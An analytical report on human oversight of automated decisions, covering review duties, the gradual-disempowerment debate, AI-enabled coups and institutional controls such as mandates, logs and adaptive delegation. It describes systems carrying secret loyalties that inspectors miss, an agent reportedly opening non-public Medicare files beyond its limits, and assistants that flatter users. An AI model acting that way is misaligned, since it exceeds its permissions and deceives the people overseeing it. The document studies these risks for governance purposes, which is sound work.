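Green's second argument is that rules requiring human review make bad systems look safe. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, largely because they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, finding that he would have received the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, since the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to use it otherwise.

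Rules requiring human review can also shift blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false face-recognition match. Their chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective. Yet the chief had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent, and he and the suppliers had far more say than the detective over whether the city used it.

Green would therefore require the main check before the system is in use. The agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the system. If officials trust a system only when staff override it often, Green would have them improve it or stop using it.

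This might have stopped Robodebt, because the government would have had to publish its method of averaging income before using it. The Dutch tax authority would have had to defend its use of nationality. But public approval depends on the public's judgement, and the Dutch parliament had itself demanded harsh action against fraud. A justification can also go out of date. If the supplier updates the fraud score a year after approval, the evidence no longer describes the system in use.

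Green's evidence comes largely from experiments and American courts, and it mostly concerns whether human review makes predictions more accurate. He also cites an exception, the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who caught many of the tool's wrong scores. The research supports his claim that officials cannot assume review will work, but it doesn't show that review never works or that accuracy is the only reason to want it.

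### What review is for

One reason for human review is that some cases don't fit the rule. Caseworkers judged recent separations better than the software did, for example, because they telephoned the claimants. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves weighing someone's circumstances, but he doubts that staff can exercise it while a score influences what they pay attention to.

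A person harmed by a decision also needs someone to answer her. Ji criticises debates about oversight for concentrating on the official's judgement, when it also matters whether the person affected can understand, question and change the decision. A right to human intervention at least lets her question it.

Review on request has an advantage over routine approval because the person affected can add information that wasn't used to calculate the score. A woman who fled a violent partner, for example, can explain why she moved house twice. Reviewers do best when they have this kind of extra information. A caseworker who approves refusals all day usually sees only the file used to calculate the score.

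However, this puts the work on people who have already lost money. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 200 families. If 40 of them ask for a review and the reviewer corrects three-quarters of those cases, 30 families get their money and 170 do not. Better explanations would help more people to ask. The woman would know what to dispute if her letter gave "two changes of address" as the reason for the refusal. The information rights in the SCHUFA ruling are therefore useful even where the review itself is weak.

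### Conditions for effective review

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theory by Sterz and colleagues in which a reviewer must meet four conditions. She must be able to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of herself (for example, not exhausted), and want to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds conditions for the organisation, such as enough time and clear responsibilities. The table applies these conditions to the caseworker and compares them with the four laws.

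| Condition | What the caseworker needs | What the laws require |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The claimant's documents and the reasons for the score | An interpretable system (AI Act); other relevant information (California) |
| Power | Authority to grant a flagged claim | The AI Act and California's regulations require it expressly |
| Time | More than two minutes for a difficult file | No minimum in any of the four |
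| Skill | Practice in deciding claims, and knowledge of where the score fails | Competence and training (AI Act); ability to interpret the output (California) |
| Motive | No penalty for disagreeing, and news of her mistakes | Little, though the EU's platform work rules protect reviewers from discipline |

The laws do least to ensure that reviewers have time to examine a decision and a motive to overrule the machine. Providing either one costs the employer money or slows its work. An agency can give every caseworker an override button and a training course, then set a target of 200 refusals a day, which leaves them little time or incentive to use the button.

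Few studies have tested whole arrangements like this. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for borderline grades or for the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark too generously. The workshops collected experts' experiences and ideas for better screens, so they do not show which method catches the most errors.

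In Spatola's experiments, tools that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time, and when the tools later gave wrong guidance, people missed even obvious errors. He proposes that agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after months of use and whether they have time to look for them. A test at launch would miss any decline in staff's ability to detect failures.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that one layer of review is rarely enough. They want developers to monitor patterns across many cases and compliance staff to enforce legal duties, in addition to the person who checks individual results as they appear. The rule about house moves shows why. Suppose 30 per cent of flagged claimants have moved twice in a year, compared with 8 per cent of all claimants. A caseworker who sees 20 files a day may never notice, but an analyst with a month's data could find the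 pattern in an afternoon. None of the caseworkers would have made a mistake that individual review could correct.

### What the duty adds

Research has shown that some reviewers who have information the software lacks correct its errors, but not that a general duty to have a person approve decisions improves them. The laws that define human review in the most detail are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. A duty of review gives the caseworker formal authority and may give the claimant someone to argue with, but whether the caseworker has real authority depends mostly on her employer.

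Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which an office could measure. Suppose the caseworker disagrees with the software on 18 of 1,000 claims, granting 10 that it flagged and refusing 8 that it passed. If an investigation finds that she was right about 12 of the 18, her review corrected six more decisions than it got wrong. If she was right about only six, the office would have made six fewer errors without her review.

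With the first result, the office would still not choose to keep her. At the costs that led the manager to end routine review, checking 1,000 claims costs 4,000 euros. Six fewer errors save the office only 2,400 euros, although they save the office and the families 6,000 euros in total. In this case, a legal duty would keep a useful check that the manager has a financial reason to drop. With the second result, the same duty would make the office keep paying for a review that leaves six more families in every thousand with the wrong decision.

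## Does control pass to machines, to their owners, or to no one?

A legal duty of review can preserve a useful check in one benefits office, but whether people keep control of a whole society depends on what thousands of offices, firms and ministries do at the same time. Writers disagree about where control would go. Some expect everyone to lose it, and some expect it to pass to the people who own and configure the systems. Others expect it to stay largely where it is, because organisations adopt technology slowly and can correct it as they go.

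### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to take it. In its account, economies, states and cultures mostly serve people's interests today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people's work, taxes and cooperation.

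AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. A government currently needs taxpayers, officials who interpret its rules, and soldiers and police who could refuse an order. If AI did most of their work, the government could manage with far fewer of them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a government that lives on oil revenue and has less need to listen to citizens it hardly taxes.

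Suppose workers in a country earn 60 billion euros a year and pay 30 per cent of it in tax, while owners of capital earn 40 billion and pay 20 per cent. Workers provide 18 billion of the government's 26 billion euros in revenue, or 69 per cent. If AI triples the country's output but wages and tax rates stay the same, owners earn 240 billion and pay 48 billion. Workers still pay 18 billion, but that is now only 27 per cent of revenue. The government could afford to treat workers better, but it would risk a smaller share of its revenue by ignoring them.

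The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that already answer to citizens may survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still needs its citizens' labour, which AI might replace.

Competition then pushes firms and states to hand more decisions to machines. A firm that keeps close human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers and planners may fall behind its rivals. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff but not for software. If people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which leaves fewer people able to do the work.

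Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can spread harm to one another as well as keep one another in check. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their spending power but come to rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The companies, meanwhile, can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Culture could change too. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out with those people, but AI systems could keep spreading them.

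In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say over what the economy produces or how the state governs. In the extreme outcome, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever intended it.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 best fits the argument about competition. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code changes as output rose. This finding doesn't show that governments need their citizens less. People also fought back where software did widespread harm. English students protested until the government dropped the exam formula, and Australian claimants sued until their government gave up Robodebt's income averaging.

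Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them, such as political conflict and organised resistance. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI alone to provoke upheaval, which could change AI's course. This weakens the claim that the slide is likely, but past resistance is only a partial test. The students and claimants succeeded while their governments still needed votes, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about what happens when a government can ignore people with much less risk to itself.

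### Would the people at the top lose control too?

Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts much of this reasoning but disagrees about who would lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, he argues, wages may disappear, but income from capital will still go to people. Those who own a lot of capital will become very powerful, and everyone else will lose influence. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between them could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

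Kulveit answered that ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to protect it. He also argued that investors would struggle to own the right companies during such rapid change, and that people can receive income in name without controlling it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects taxes in the king's name. Kings once had a large say in what its predecessors collected and how the money was spent, but the king no longer decides either. A co-author added that someone who loses her savings can recover if she can still earn a wage, but not if nobody needs her work.

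The royal example shows that formal authority can outlast real authority. But a critic of the comparison pointed out that English kings lost much of their power through civil war, an execution and an overthrow, which looks more like a violent takeover than a loss nobody noticed.

Davidson's harder question is why the heads of powerful states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, since they are a small group who could ask truthful AI advisers where their choices were leading and agree to stop. Davidson's co-authors suggest several reasons they might not. Leaders could accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and each one who did so would put pressure on the others. Rivals may also fail to agree on how to split the gains from cooperating. Kulveit adds that a government's AI systems would probably serve the institution's interests, which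 may not be those of the person nominally in charge.

Davidson replied by asking why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. The argument for gradual disempowerment is weakest on this point. Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives that push towards disempowerment, but they don't show in detail how a particular president or company board would lose command. Davidson guesses that everyone losing control of obedient AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI. He studies coups and wrote his notes in a couple of days, so the figure is only one specialist's rough judgement.

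Davidson also built the strongest opposing case he could. In this scenario, many companies sell assistants that flatter their users and play down long-term risks, because customers prefer them. People come to believe that AI systems deserve resources of their own, and the few who disagree control a shrinking share of the economy. He found this more convincing than he had expected. It could happen even if the systems didn't seek power, as long as people kept buying ones that served them slightly badly.

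Davidson also thinks that people could respond to a gradual problem as it appeared, and that refusing to hand decisions to a more capable system that shared human aims could be a grave mistake. *Gradual Disempowerment* already partly answers the first point by arguing that the process may damage the institutions people would use to respond. On the second, the two sides partly mean different things by a system that shares human aims. Davidson imagines one that tells citizens the truth and represents them, whereas Kulveit asks whether a government's system would serve its citizens, its president or the government itself.

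### The people who own the systems

In the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center asked 540 technology experts, business leaders and others whether AI systems in 2035 would let people easily stay in control of most technology-aided decisions that affect their lives. *The Future of Human Agency* reports that 56 per cent answered no. Pew did not choose a random sample, so the figure describes only the people who replied.

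Many of them expected other people to be in control. Peter Lunenfeld, who teaches design at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that AI was less likely to take control than to be "taken control of from the start by already existing power structures". Ben Waber, who ran a workplace analytics company, pointed to credit ratings as an old example of a system that organisations' leaders control and the people it affects can hardly question. Rich Miller, another chief executive, predicted that users would feel they were supervising an assistant that was in fact following its developer's intentions.

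Owners can gain influence without breaking any law. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, gives the example of people freely choosing to delegate more and more decisions to tools from the two largest AI companies, whose influence grows as a result. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces that influence to control over computing power, cloud services, data, models and distribution. According to the paper, concentrated power is most harmful when people can't understand a decision, negotiate, switch providers or get a review. A benefits claimant can often get a review but can't do the other three.

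In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 55 per cent of a panel of European experts were especially concerned about concentration of power, a larger share than for other threats to democracy such as disinformation (46 per cent) and algorithmic discrimination (41 per cent). These figures don't measure how concentrated power has become.

The extreme case is a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, start from the same observation as Kulveit and colleagues, that even dictators depend on other people. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems, and describe three ways in which it could remove that dependence:

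- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him.
- Someone who builds a system could give it a secret loyalty that inspectors miss, and it might act on that loyalty after an army has put it to use.
- Senior people in an AI company or government could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

Much of this transfer of control could begin as ordinary, authorised delegation. For example, a president who lawfully automates a ministry to save money also removes officials who might later have refused an unlawful order.

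Some recent events fit the prediction that owners gain influence. RealPage recommended rents to competing landlords, and lenders refused loans on the basis of SCHUFA's scores. But exclusive access has been hard to keep. A column in Mint, *Data-centre slowdown*, notes that the lead in AI models changes hands regularly and that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind American ones. A lead of a few months may be too short for a company to turn into political power, though that depends on how much the leading system can do in that time.

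This account's weakest assumption is that owners can direct what they own. OpenAI apparently took weeks to find out that its agent had opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal. Shareholders also own companies they barely control. Davidson and colleagues' scenarios depend on AI systems that reliably obey someone. If developers can't build such systems, ownership may bring legal liability without much control.

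### Slow adoption and external limits

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades and through choices that people can influence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Once a company has built a model, it has to turn the model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

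Faster progress in the laboratory speeds up only part of the process of adopting AI. Suppose a new model takes six months to build, and a fraud-detection product based on it takes another year. An agency's caseworkers then need two years to learn how to use it, and the agency needs three more to change its procedures and get legal approval. If AI halves the time it takes to build the model, the agency finishes after six and a quarter years instead of six and a half.

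Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology and should stay there, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. One such limit is slow institutions, such as air traffic control, which still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss another limit, developers' need to test products such as self-driving cars in the real world, where the public may not want to take part.

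Some evidence from 2026 fits this view. Albania's AI minister was awarding no tenders a year after the prime minister announced it would award them all. Mint's columnist observes that AI systems may solve famous mathematical problems while his bank still lacks a reliable chatbot. Jane Gould, a Pew respondent, described a division of labour that may last. Her car's navigation system chose the route from Switzerland to England, but her family had chosen to go there. Programmers do something similar when they choose what to build and leave most coding decisions to an agent.

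Software companies are the clearest exception. At He and colleagues' company, AI tools came to write most of the code changes, and much of the decline in human review happened in about a year. AI developers can also shorten the learning stage by changing a default. Narayanan and Kapoor report that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. Then OpenAI introduced automatic switching between models with GPT-5, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Users no longer had to learn when to choose a thinking model, because OpenAI had taken over some of that choice.

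Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would affect society slowly even if its capabilities improved quickly. They therefore argue that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should by itself change confidence in their view. The main challenge to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this will begin within two to ten years and produce systems so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer matter.

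In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement and that even if it happened, it wouldn't remove the limits outside the technology. Narayanan (2026) was more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?* He told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This change is reasonable, but it makes the framework less useful in the case that most worries its critics.

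Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where it moves from slow adoption to continued human control. Slow change gives people time to notice a problem, but someone with power has to act on it, and in the Dutch childcare affair and Robodebt that took years. They partly accept this when they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so it describes what people could do with the time, not necessarily what they will do.

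### How all three can be true

The three accounts disagree less than they seem to, because control over a decision has several parts. Suppose a country's 300 benefits offices adopt fraud software over ten years. People keep the right to decide, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, because caseworkers still sign the letters, ministers can cancel the contracts and parliament can change the law. By the end, two suppliers serve 280 of the offices and set most of the criteria, including which patterns of earnings look suspicious. Nobody in particular sets the pace. One supplier would like to give caseworkers more time to check each file, but it would lose business because offices choose whichever supplier costs less per claim.

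The accounts could also describe different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they can't see beyond the world they describe, in which AI is much more advanced than it is today. Adoption could therefore be slow now, and people could still lose influence later. Davidson finds gradual disempowerment most convincing when it affects everyone except a small elite. That elite wouldn't need to seize power, because ordinary competition would weaken everybody else.

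Even supporters of the normal-technology view recognise the danger of depending on suppliers. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur on the risk that businesses become locked in to AI companies. Slow adoption doesn't remove that risk, since an organisation that takes ten years to adopt a system may also take years to leave it.

The clearest way to tell these accounts apart would be to see how reliably AI systems do what their owners tell them. More obedient systems would make it less likely that everyone loses control, but they could make it easier for a small group to take power unless rules also settle whose instructions the systems follow.

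### Spread AI widely or restrict it?

The three accounts lead to conflicting advice about several policies.

| Policy | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Give several organisations access to the most powerful AI | No small group could use it alone to seize power (Davidson and colleagues) | More competitors could mean more pressure to drop human checks, on Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning |
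| Limit what AI may decide or own | Institutions would still need people (Kulveit and colleagues) | It could block better decisions (Davidson), and institutions should adapt to harms instead of trying to prevent them all (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
| Give governments more power over AI companies | They could tax, inspect and restrain them | A government that needs its citizens less might use that power against them |

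Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to work mostly as a stopgap, because companies will try harder to get round limits that cost them more money, and countries that impose limits may fall behind those that don't. They want international coordination, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into deployment and into institutions that can recover from harm. They return to this in a May 2026 essay on whether AI risks call for extraordinary government intervention, warning in the subtitle against skipping "the hard work of AI governance".

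Davidson thinks leaders could agree to stop a dangerous AI race partly because so few companies and countries are involved. But those same few would be in the best position to concentrate power. Spreading the strongest systems to hundreds of organisations would reduce that danger but make an agreement harder to reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether anyone can hold those with power to account and contest their decisions.

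There are also options between spreading AI and restricting it. Davidson and colleagues propose that several stakeholders share access to the strongest systems and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Neither proposal requires releasing the strongest systems to everyone. A benefits agency with three suppliers could replace one that refused to explain its scores. But if the agency paid all three by the number of claims they processed, the supplier that left caseworkers the least time to check the scores would earn the most.

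## Which changes to institutions could keep people in charge of delegated decisions?

An agency can use its supplier contracts and its own rules to set out what software may do with a claim and when that permission ends. Caseworkers can't set these limits by reviewing claims, because they see one claim at a time, after other people have decided how the software works.

### Mandates that run out

A mandate is a defined grant of authority. Someone who authorises a solicitor to sell her house has not authorised him to sell her car, but organisations are often much vaguer about what AI agents may do. *Back to the Future*, a paper by staff at NIST, the US standards institute, describes how people commonly share their passwords with agents. The agent can then do anything the employee can do, and the records attribute its actions to the employee.

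Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a stricter approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An agent's authority should cover only what the task needs, last for a set time or session, and not pass to other agents. Nobody should be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. IMDA also prefers limits built into the access system to written instructions. An agent may disregard an instruction not to use a tool, but it can't easily use one that the system won't let it call. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations stay legally accountable for what their agents do.

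One of IMDA's case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a new digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, and the limits on expense claims and the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.

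An end date returns a decision to people unless someone renews the software's permission, whereas under a permanent permission the software keeps the decision until someone objects. This addresses the slow spread of delegation that no one chose. But renewal takes work and can become another formality. An organisation with 200 agents on three-month mandates would have 800 renewals a year, or about three every working day.

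Governments are less ready for this than companies. At a November 2026 webinar, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer said that each grant of authority to an AI agent should record who gave it and for whom, which acts it permits, its limits, how long it is valid and whether the agent may pass it on. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, she rated national ID systems as strong at confirming who approved an action, but said the means of confirming that a specific action falls within an agent's authority are still "to be built".

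The main objection to mandates is that they limit what software can do without making it do those things well. Fraud software that flags women who have fled violent partners may be within its mandate. Limits can also fail to prevent harm that builds up from small actions. If an agent may pay up to 500 euros without approval, 400 wrong payments can cost 200,000 euros and break no rule. A ceiling on the total, like Terminal 3's, would stop this, but it would not show that one employee got too much and another too little.

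Some agents also get round their limits, as OpenAI's did on the Medicare portal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to introduce them gradually. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Organisations that follow this advice will give up some of the savings that led them to consider agents.

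### Records of who did what

If five agents share one employee's login, an investigator can't tell which of them deleted a file. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that one central system issue and track these identities. Each agent's records should also show whether it acted independently or for a particular user.

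In October 2026 NIST published ten principles for such systems, including a log that the agent cannot alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST says current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all of them. Some governments are going ahead anyway. The United Arab Emirates requires every federal agent to connect to a "control tower" that logs the agent's actions and reasoning, as McMullen describes in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. McMullen runs an identity company and has an interest in governments buying such systems, but makes a sound point that governments should keep the log themselves. Otherwise they depend on a company's account of what its agent did, as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

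Logs help people reconstruct a decision afterwards, but only if someone reads them. Even at Anthropic, people see only a few of the records that its monitoring flags. A log of an agent's reasoning may also mislead because, as IMDA warns, the steps a model writes down may not faithfully explain what it did.

Public registers are meant to let outsiders see which algorithms an agency uses. Most depend on agencies to fill them in, and many entries are missing. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems. Only about 5 per cent of these were in the Dutch public register, which was then nearly two years old. Britain made similar records compulsory for central departments in 2024, and a parliamentary committee found that only 33 had been published by January 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, public bodies will have to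 register their high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries on policing and migration will be in a section that the public can't see.

There is even less evidence about who uses registers. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who study technology and the welfare state, criticised the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki in 2021 as "ethics theater". A claimant is unlikely to look up the software used to produce her letter, and the entry would describe the system, not her case. Registers probably help most when a specialist uses them on her behalf. The lawyer and journalists who exposed the Dutch childcare affair spent years trying to find out how the tax authority picked families, and a complete register could have given them a starting point.

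### Decisions that only people may make

Some proposals would keep certain decisions out of software's hands however well it performs. The grounds differ from one decision to another.

| Decision | An existing or proposed rule | Ground for reserving it |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Since 1978, French law has barred courts from judging someone's behaviour on the basis of automated personality profiling | A defendant should be able to answer to someone who can understand and respond |
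| Dismissal | The EU's platform work rules require a person to make the decision | The worker loses her income, and someone must be able to hear her explanation |
| War | The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people; in 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Killing is irreversible, and someone must bear moral responsibility for it |
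| Lawmaking | Albania's Constitutional Court held that public powers stay with the body to which the law gave them | Voters can remove legislators |

None of these grounds depends on software being inaccurate, so unlike an argument from accuracy, they don't weaken as the software improves. But reserving a decision for people can lead to worse outcomes. The discretion of the mid-Atlantic bail judges, for example, led to about 24 more cases of misconduct for every 1,000 defendants. Someone who wants judges to keep these decisions on principle may think the principle justifies that harm, but other people would suffer part of it.

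Companies also keep some decisions with people for practical reasons. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos, which sells the platform that runs the agent, says it saves $121,000 a year in software licences. Its account gives no error rates.

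The usual objection is that software can still prepare a decision that only a person may make. For example, a minister can sign an order drawn up from a machine's list of targets. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, accept that a nominal right to intervene isn't enough, and want a higher standard of review for decisions on jobs, housing, health care, finance and benefits. French law goes further by restricting both who makes the judgment and what it may rest on. Courts would find the second restriction harder to enforce, because only the judge knows how much a score influenced her.

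### A say for workers and citizens

The warehouse supervisor could cancel a warning but could not change the 30-minute threshold behind it. Collective control gives people a say over such rules. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, to introduce a technical system that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, it has also been easier for councils to call in an expert when they have to assess AI.

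This right has limits. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that a works council could not block a company's rules on ChatGPT, because employees used it in a browser through their own accounts, which the employer could not see. Many small firms have no council. Negotiation also takes time, though the economists Jäger, Noy and Schoefer concluded in 2022 that co-determination had close to zero or slightly positive effects on firms. The research they drew on wasn't about AI, where delays may do more harm because systems change every few months.

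Works councils also represent the employees who use a system, but the system may harm other people instead. A council at the Dutch tax authority could have protected the staff who checked childcare benefit claims without helping the parents who made them.

Citizens' assemblies and juries try to fill this gap by bringing together randomly chosen people to hear evidence and make recommendations. In 2019, two 18-member juries in Coventry and Manchester spent five days considering whether an AI system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of its decisions. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney transplants, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. A technical team could not have derived that distinction from the data. But the juries' conclusions were only advisory, and the organisers chose the question. An agency that wanted approval could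 ask a jury how to introduce a fraud score without asking whether to have one.

Almeida and colleagues argue that because AI agents set rules for others, the people affected should help design those rules, not just be consulted occasionally. They favour many centres of authority over one regulator or a large council, with local trials that people document, audit and supervise. Their example is GovAI, an Australian platform where public servants can test AI tools in a controlled setting. The platform is for public employees, so claimants would have a say only if an agency brought them in. Having many centres of authority can also leave a claimant unsure which one can change the rule that harmed her.

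### Authority that follows performance

Adaptive delegation adjusts a mandate as evidence comes in, because a fixed mandate can become too generous or too strict as conditions change. Australia's cyber security agency recommends a simple version for defending networks, in which autonomy increases only as confidence and checks mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

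Dixon has worked out a formal version in which an organisation weights the AI's recommendation against a reference process, and can take decisions back by lowering the AI's weight. The weight comes from a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of choices when one can't see the true state and must infer it from noisy evidence. In each period, the organisation uses new evidence to update its beliefs about current conditions, chooses a weight for the AI and acts. It keeps the AI's stated confidence separate from its record of reliability, so the AI doesn't gain authority just by stating high confidence. When Dixon replayed historical market data, the policy's investment results were competitive with those of the simpler policies.

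A simplified example for the benefits office shows how the updating works. Suppose the fraud software is either sound, with an error rate of 1 per cent, or faulty, with a rate of 5 per cent. The office starts with a 10 per cent chance that it is faulty. It then checks 400 random claims and applies Bayes' rule:

new odds of a fault = old odds × (chance of this many errors if faulty ÷ chance if sound)

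The chance of a fault falls below 1 per cent if the check finds 8 software errors, stays at about 10 per cent if it finds 10, and rises to about 75 per cent if it finds 12. The office could set a rule in advance that if the chance is above 50 per cent, the software decides only half as many claims until someone finds the cause.

The rule is precise, but it depends on its assumptions. If the true error rate were 3 per cent, the office would expect 12 errors and conclude that the rate was probably 5 per cent, because the model allows only two possible rates. The office also has to know which decisions were errors. If caseworkers decide the 400 claims independently and get 6 per cent wrong, they will disagree with sound software on about 28 claims. The software will be wrong in only about four of these, so someone must investigate all 28 before counting the software's errors.

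Dixon's model assumes that the organisation has a validated reference process, can quantify how much risk it will accept, and can blend two recommendations. An investor can move 30 per cent of the way towards the AI's portfolio, but an office that must either accept or refuse each claim can't blend recommendations in this way. It would have to vary the share of claims that the software decides.

The strongest objection is that an organisation can adapt only to what it measures. An office that counts all errors together will give more authority to software that improves on ordinary renewals but gets worse on recent separations.

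### The caseworker's office, redesigned

The benefits office could adopt all five proposals at once, since they address different parts of control: who has the right to decide, whose contribution determined the result, and who can stop or reverse it.

| Proposal | What the office does | Which question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Lets the software grant claims for six months, or until the supplier updates it | Who has the right to decide; the end date also stops the software | Whether it decides well |
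| Records | Keeps the software version, the score, the main reasons and the caseworker's view before she saw them | Whose contribution determined the result | Whether anyone reads them |
| Reserved decisions | Lets only a caseworker who has tried to phone the claimant refuse or suspend | Who has the right to decide | How far the score sways her |
| Collective control | Gives a panel of claimants and staff a vote on the cut-off and the factors in the score | Who can reverse a rule | Individual claims |
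| Adaptive delegation | Has caseworkers decide 400 claims a month without the software and uses the results to set its share | Whose contribution determined the result; bad results also cut the software's share | Errors that both make |

Suppose the woman who fled a violent partner moved house twice in a year, and the software flags her for it. It can no longer stop her rent money. A caseworker phones her, hears why she moved and grants the claim. The file lists the two moves as the reason for the flag. An analyst who finds the same reason in hundreds of files takes it to the panel, which votes to remove the factor. In the old office, the woman would have had to appeal, and the rule would have kept flagging other people.

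Most of the staff time goes to the reserved decisions. If the office handles 20,000 claims a month and the software flags 20 per cent, caseworkers must phone 4,000 claimants. At half an hour each, that takes 2,000 hours. The monthly sample of 400 adds only about 160 hours, because caseworkers would already be handling the 80 or so flagged claims in it. Both tasks together would take about 15 full-time caseworkers. The panel could decide openly whether to raise the cut-off, which would save hours but let more overpayments through.

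Cutting the software's share would be harder. The software grants 16,000 claims a month, and taking back half of them would need another 4,000 hours a month, or almost 29 more caseworkers, whom the office can't hire in a week. It could pause its reassessments of existing claims, which it took on only because the software reduced the work each decision required. So the mandate should also limit the number of decisions.

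### Where the proposals conflict

Consultation delays fixes as well as harmful changes. If the supplier offers a fix that would cut the error rate from 5 to 1 per cent, and the panel takes two months to approve it, the software makes 1,600 avoidable errors in the meantime. One solution is to let staff restrict the software or install an urgent fix immediately and explain it to the panel afterwards, but require a vote before giving the software more authority. The supplier may still describe every update as urgent. Exchanges have a similar rule for circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically.

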